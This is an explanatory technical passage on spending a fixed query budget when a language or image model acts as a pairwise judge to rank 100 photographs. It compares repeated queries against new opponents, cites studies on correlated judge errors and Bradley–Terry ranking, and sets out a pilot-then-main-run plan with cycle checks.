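With 2,200 queries, a program could sort 100 photographs by repeating each comparison until one item led by three verdicts. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on every pair, this averages 3.74 queries per comparison, or about 2,140 queries for the worst case of 573 comparisons. All seven comparisons in a late search would then be right 99% of the time, compared with 48% if each were queried only once.

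These figures are calculated as if every error were due to chance. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 38% of the street-safety pairs in the test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, while the newer image judges changed only about 8% of their verdicts between runs. These two rates come from different judges and tasks, but if a street judge had both, most of its errors would recur when a query was repeated, so repetition would not remove them from the sort. A fitted ranking that compares each item with many opponents is safer for such a judge.

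### Evidence on repeats and new pairs

A limited search found no study that gave an image judge the same number of queries under both plans, so the case for new opponents rests mainly on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues found that when text judges voted repeatedly, their errors usually fell on the same pairs, which is when repeats help least. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues found that when ranking documents on a tight query budget, one query per pair in random order often did better than two, although their rule for conflicting verdicts was unusually harsh.

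A theoretical result also favors repeated comparisons. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider preferences that differ between contexts, where a context is one user with one task. They prove that when the goal is to rank items by average score across contexts, one comparison per context can give the wrong ranking, however many contexts the researcher samples.

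Suppose B beats A 75% of the time in two-thirds of contexts, and A beats B 95% of the time in the rest. A wins only 48% of all comparisons, so single comparisons put B ahead. On the Bradley–Terry scale, however, B leads by 1.1 in two-thirds of contexts and A leads by 2.9 in the rest, so A is ahead by about 0.25 on average. Single comparisons cannot reveal this, because they don't show how strong the preference is in any one context.

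The number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the gap between items shrinks. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods varies the number at random from context to context, and in a simulation it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context.

This matters for a designer who averages over several wordings or roles and wants strong preferences to count for more. It doesn't matter with one judge and one question, because there is only one context, or when the aim is to predict which photograph would win most often, because single comparisons estimate that directly.

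Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had older Gemini models compare published articles in both orders and concluded that the method scales poorly. They inferred an error rate of 22% to 41% from the win totals, assuming independent errors at a single rate. Under that assumption, an article becomes less likely to get exactly its correct total as the collection grows. This need not count against adding opponents, because a good ranking doesn't require exact totals. With a 30% error rate and one query for every pair, chance would typically move an item about 6 places in a list of 25 and about 11 in a list of 100, which is a smaller share of the longer list.

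### A plan for 2,200 queries

For 100 photographs, a designer could divide the budget as follows.

| Stage | Pairs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 15 random photographs, every pair twice in each order | 105 | 420 |
| Main run: new pairs, one query each in random order | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Reserve for refusals and unreadable replies | – | 80 |

The pilot provides 210 pairs of identical queries, about as many as the earlier test for chance variation and order effects. Sending the repeats some hours apart is worthwhile in case the provider's system changes.

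The 15 photographs also form 455 triples. The program can count cycles twice, first using one randomly chosen verdict per pair and then using the majority of all four verdicts, leaving out triples that contain a two–two split. Cycles that disappear in the second count were probably due to chance. If many remain, the judge may be applying different criteria to different pairs. The designer can then add fixed criteria to the prompt and repeat the pilot. There is no established limit for how many cycles are acceptable, so the count is most useful for comparing prompts or models. A second pilot would use another 420 queries, leaving about 1,280 for new pairs in the main run.

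If the two orders conflict on fewer than half of the closely matched pairs, the main run goes ahead. The program chooses pairs at random but gives each pilot photograph about 22 new opponents and each of the others about 36, so that every photograph has about 36 in total. The standard error against evenly matched opponents is then about 0.33. Skipping the pilot would have reduced it only to 0.30. When fitting the scores, the program should count each pilot pair as one comparison, with each of its four verdicts worth a quarter of a win, so that the repeats do not make the scores look more precise than they are.

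If the two orders give conflicting verdicts on more than half of those pairs, the program can instead query 850 new pairs in both orders, which gives each photograph about 19 opponents. A conflict rate that high is also a good reason to try another judge first.

The main run provides another check on cycles without extra queries. With about 36% of all pairs compared, roughly 7,800 of the 161,700 triples will have a verdict on all three pairs. The cyclic share of these triples estimates the share in the whole collection, as Pokharel and colleagues show for pairs chosen at random.

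A designer who wants a sorted list can use the same pilot and then sort the photographs by binary insertion. Repeating each comparison until one photograph leads by two verdicts takes about 1,400 of the remaining 1,780 queries if the judge is right 90% of the time. The other 380 or so can be used to compare photographs a few places apart in the finished list, where contradictions that the sort missed are most likely to appear.
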